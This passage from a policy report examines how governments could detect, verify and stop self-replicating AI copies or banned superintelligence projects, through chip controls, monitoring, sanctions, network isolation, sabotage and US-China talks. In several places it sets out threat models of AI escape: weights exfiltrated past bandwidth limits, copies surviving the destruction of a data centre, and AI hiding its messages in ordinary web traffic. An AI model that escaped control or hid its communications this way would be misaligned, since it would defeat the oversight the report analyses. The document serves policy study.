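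A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could check how the chips are used by repeating a sample of that work on computers that both sides trust. Another method limits the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could send out enough data to answer users' questions but not enough to take part in a larger training run.

That connection limit would not stop a finished model from running, but it could slow the model's transfer elsewhere. If a group of chips could send out one megabyte a second, transferring a 4-gigabyte model would take a little over an hour, and a 700-gigabyte model about eight days. Guards would therefore have some time to react if the model were large, but very little if it were small.

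Scher and Thiergart think many AI agreements can probably be verified, but they say most of their methods need years of research first. They were working at MIRI, as were the main drafters of the superintelligence treaty, so the two works are not independent. Verification also needs some participation from the country under inspection, which is the greater problem for C. If A refuses to admit inspectors, C can still use satellite images, sales records and informants, but these are more useful for finding buildings than for learning what the computers inside are doing.

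The next table sets out the main tools.

| Tool | What somebody must detect | Who must agree | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Where chips go and who uses them | Countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Smuggling, existing chips, home-made chips |
| Monitoring of large data centres | Groups of chips and what they are doing | The host state, if inspectors are to enter | Scattered sites; copies small enough to run elsewhere |
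| Customer checks by cloud providers | The real user of an account | States where the providers operate | Front companies, stolen accounts, orders below the threshold |
| Sanctions on hosts | The company housing the copies | States whose banks and suppliers the host needs | New company names; copies in private homes |
| Network isolation | Copies' traffic, or all traffic with the state | Network carriers and neighbouring states | Other routes; copies already abroad |
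| Sabotage or force | The right computers or building | Nobody in practice, though the attack may be illegal | Retaliation, a wrong target, backup copies |

### If A shelters the violator

If the person who released the system lives in A and A's government leaves him alone, putting him on trial and stopping the copies are separate aims for C. A constitution like Russia's prevents A from extraditing him, but A could still switch off the servers running the copies. C could therefore ask for that first and argue about extradition later. A government that would never hand over a citizen might agree, especially if the copies were also harming companies in A.

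C would have some support in international law. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters, because it must have known the mines were there. The court reasoned that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Governments disagree about how far this principle applies to computers. A could also claim that it knew nothing, though a detailed warning from C would make that claim harder to maintain.

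Limits on chip exports would do little against the man, who may need only a published model and a few rented servers, but they could put pressure on A. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may restrict imports from them. This comes close to a penalty for being a safe haven, although it concerns evading chip controls rather than sheltering criminals. Such a penalty would also hurt universities and companies in A that had done nothing wrong.

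Monitoring data centres would help only if the offender used a large facility. Customer checks by cloud companies abroad would help more, because criminals in safe havens often rent servers in other countries. But the American checks apply to companies using hundreds of chips, and an offender might rent ten under a false name. Catching him would require identity checks on small customers too, like those banks already carry out. Cloud companies would then have to collect personal data on millions of innocent people, which governments could misuse and thieves could steal. These checks would still miss a system that broke into other people's computers, because it would not need an account.

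If he uses a hosting company in A, C can sanction it, though the records of Aeza and Garantex suggest that this would disrupt the business for months rather than close it permanently. C can also ask network carriers to block the company's addresses. This is much less drastic than isolating a country, but the company's legitimate customers would also lose their connections.

C's police could try to delete the copies remotely, much as the FBI removed Qakbot from infected computers. Deleting them from machines in A would probably be a crime under A's law, and a host state may treat it as one, as the FSB's case against an FBI agent in the Invita affair shows. Physical force would be hard to justify against a single criminal and could not undo the release.

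### If A runs the system itself

A government that runs a banned system will not prosecute anyone for it and can hide the work behind military secrecy. Scher and colleagues designed their draft treaty with this danger in mind. They distinguish countries that refuse to join from members that secretly cheat.

The draft begins with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but did nothing about others, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to computing power for permitted uses, and by threatening sanctions where that fails.

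Members would stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join the treaty, and would try to prevent smuggling. If one of those countries still worked towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then take stronger steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. A state could therefore face coercion under a treaty it had never accepted. Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, but a government that doubts the danger will see the coercion only as two great powers protecting their lead.

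A covert project inside a member state would have to hide its chips, electricity use and staff, and the draft relies on several sources of evidence to find it. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections requested by other members. Officials would also interview researchers, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues accept that they cannot predict how well this would work.

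The draft would be less useful against self-replicating AI than against superintelligence. Scher and colleagues rely on stopping dangerous systems before anyone has trained them, and say that a system that is dangerous just to run would require more invasive controls. A government that adapted a published model to spread itself might never cross a training threshold.

Other tools are also weaker against a government. State A can run the system in its own data centres, where no cloud company checks customers, and sanctions on a host have little effect when the host is the defence ministry. Export limits can slow a state that depends on foreign chips, but they also encourage it to make its own. Trump acknowledged this about China in November 2026, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Network isolation could reduce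 the spread of copies, but State A could still release them from a rented server abroad.

### Leaving the agreement

A member that wanted a banned system could also leave the treaty openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined how earlier arms-control and environmental treaties end. None set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse, but most covered withdrawal by individual members. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a limit on training and cannot switch off one another's computers. In that scenario, powerful members would face few material penalties for breaking the rules and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

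Finke recommends that members be required to give four months' notice before leaving the treaty. Finke considers a state outside the treaty that has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond when the data centre opened. With a longer notice period, the member could still be bound by the treaty while its rival overtook it.

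This reasoning assumes that construction is slow and visible. If an outsider needs only a published model and chips it already has, the work could take days, and no practical notice period would be short enough.

Giving notice also does not guarantee that a withdrawal is lawful. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A government that has already lost its reputation may have little left to deter it from breaking an AI treaty.

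### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which needs no treaty. If one state tried to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, so no state could expect to succeed.

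Rivals would first spy on the project, then use cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, and if these failed they might attack its power supply or data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that states make these steps clear in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

The proposal's advantage is that it does not need A's consent. It suits a large training project, which rivals can probably find and have time to act against. A government might also prefer inspections to the constant threat of sabotage, and so could be willing to negotiate.

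Rivals have to act before training ends. Afterwards, State A can store copies of the weights in many places, and those copies would survive the destruction of a data centre. Rivals can also see only part of a project, so they may misjudge its purpose and attack an ordinary commercial data centre or miss the dangerous one. State A may not believe that an attack was limited. If it has nuclear weapons, an enemy's malware in its military networks could look like preparation for war.

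Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop it permanently. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed around 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant in about 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and expanded its programme. The malware also spread to many computers outside the plant, although its makers had designed it for a very specific target.

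Using force openly would also be legally difficult, because the United Nations Charter allows it only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which the United States, China and Russia can each veto. An exception for irreversible dangers, which supporters might defend on the grounds that waiting for an attack makes no sense, would let any state bomb a rival's laboratory on the basis of its own secret intelligence.

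### If A cannot find or stop the copies

State A may be willing to enforce the ban but have too few specialists, or control only part of its territory. Deterrence is then pointless, because A's government isn't choosing to do wrong. Export limits would be almost useless too, because the copies run on devices that people in A already own.

Technical help is a better response. A could invite foreign inspectors into its data centres and ask cloud companies to check unusual customers. It could also authorise foreign specialists to remove copies from computers on its territory, which would avoid the legal objection to C's police acting alone. US Cyber Command has sent teams to look for malware on government networks in more than 20 countries, with those governments' permission. Copies on household devices would be harder to reach.

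Payments from other states could solve part of the incentive problem. In the earlier example, removing the copies would cost a small country $30 million more than it saved, so other states would need to contribute just over $30 million to make the work worthwhile. They would also have to agree on who pays and make sure that governments don't neglect their networks in the hope of being paid to clean them up.

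Internet providers could disconnect infected customers if the copies on their computers produced recognisable traffic. An AI system that rewrote its own programs, or hid its messages in ordinary web traffic, would be harder to identify than the Conficker worm, whose daily list of addresses researchers could predict.

Isolating the whole country would limit the movement of copies across its border but not their growth inside it. As before, let g be the number of new copies that each copy starts in a week and q the share that A removes, and suppose that m more then arrive from abroad. If A removes copies fast enough for the number to settle, it settles at

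number of copies = m ÷ [1 − (1 + g) × (1 − q)]

With g at 0.5, q at 0.5 and 1,000 arrivals a week, A levels off at 4,000 copies. Halving the arrivals cuts that to 2,000. But if A removes only a quarter of the copies each week, the number keeps growing even if no more arrive. Isolation therefore helps a country that is already cleaning up its networks far more than one that isn't.

Disconnecting state A from the internet would also be hard to arrange. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, stopped serving Russian customers, but Russia stayed online through other carriers. ICANN refused Ukraine's request to disable Russian domains, saying it had to remain neutral. Cutting A off completely would require cooperation from its neighbours and satellite companies. It would also leave hospitals, families and journalists in A without connections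 and make it harder for foreign specialists to help.

### RAND's last resorts

In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, examined what governments could do if a hostile AI had already spread around the world. He considered using other software against it, shutting down the internet globally, and detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

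Each option has serious problems. Software that hunted the AI through other people's computers might have to copy itself onto them without the owners' permission, and it too could get out of control. Engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, so a global shutdown would require thousands of network operators to act together. A nuclear pulse would damage power grids and hospitals over a large area, while some protected computers would survive. Vermeer concluded that none of the three options was dependable and that governments needed to prepare better ones.

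His scenario is more extreme than the slow copying between household devices that Anthropic expects. A government that used such measures against a minor outbreak would do much more harm than the AI. The study better supports acting while the copies are few and responders can still isolate individual computers.

### Surveillance and the incentive to join

The measures that would find small copies are also the easiest to abuse. Counting chips in data centres affects a limited number of companies, but searching for copies in homes could require software that inspects private computers or network traffic, which a government could also use to find critics. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively, and that doing so would be morally undesirable in any case.

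They admit that even their narrower system could help authoritarian governments, since it would concentrate AI infrastructure in monitored places and track researchers. They reply that superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power, and that clear limits and transparency would reduce abuse. That reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely, and it offers little to a researcher in a country where the police would ignore the limits.

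Export controls can make states less willing to join a treaty if they see the controls as a way to keep rivals behind. A treaty can instead offer members benefits that outsiders lack. The Montreal Protocol (1987), which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members and later created a fund to help poorer members comply. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, and there is no substitute for the strategic advantage that some governments expect from AI.

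### Would a shared danger bring more cooperation?

Unlike most ransomware gangs, AI copies that spread unpredictably would also harm their host state. Removing them would not require that state to extradite a citizen, admit his guilt or give up a useful informant. On this view, even a government that has ignored hundreds of hacking complaints would have reason to respond to one about uncontrolled AI.

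Harm at home has sometimes changed a government's behaviour. In 2023, after criminals in Myanmar had defrauded and imprisoned many Chinese citizens, China pressed the authorities and armed groups there to act, and they handed over tens of thousands of suspects. Xi Jinping told Trump in November 2026 that cooperation between China and the United States against online fraud had produced results, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

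The Chernobyl disaster also led to rapid agreement. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days after the explosion in April 1986, until detectors in Sweden picked up the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires them to promptly report nuclear accidents with effects across borders. The convention did not limit the building of reactors.

Sceptics can answer that the disaster had to happen first. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument from Chatham House, a British research institute, that meaningful global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only if it can build on existing institutions. Before a crisis, governments can disagree about how serious the danger is, and they may hope that others will pay to remove it.

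Competition is another obstacle. A ransomware gang brings its host state limited benefits, but leaders think advanced AI could decide which country is dominant. Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his abbreviation for "super intelligence"). A government that believes this may accept a risk of losing control, or may suspect that a rival's warning is meant to slow it down.

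Copies could also make governments more hostile to one another. If software from American computers broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. Asking for help would reveal which systems were vulnerable. Governments that share a danger therefore seem more likely to warn each other and help remove copies than to allow inspections of military laboratories or surrender suspects.

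### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their current trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue, with the next round due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House also promised that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

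Such a channel could help officials avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if they know when to use it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor who asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end. If the channel covers only attacks on infrastructure, a company that discovers copies of a self-replicating AI spreading quietly through television boxes may have no incident to report.

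Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. He said it aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

The public results were modest. In the Chinese account, Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but the account mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". No written statement from the meeting included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In any case,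 the agreement would not cover a civilian system that copied itself.

Trump said that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards were good, but that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The two leaders also met Putin in Shenzhen, and Trump said all three broadly agreed that they needed to pay attention to some uses of AI to prevent security threats. On nuclear weapons, by contrast, the three issued a written declaration and agreed to talks on reducing the risks.

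Other events that week made cooperation harder. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the meeting, and China had threatened countermeasures. Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Several analysts quoted by The Straits Times before the summit had expected the scandal to do less damage.

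By early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue or a working incident channel. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen, and two months is a short time to set up a secure channel between rivals. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A shared definition of an incident and a named office on each side would be much smaller steps, but the two governments have not yet announced either.
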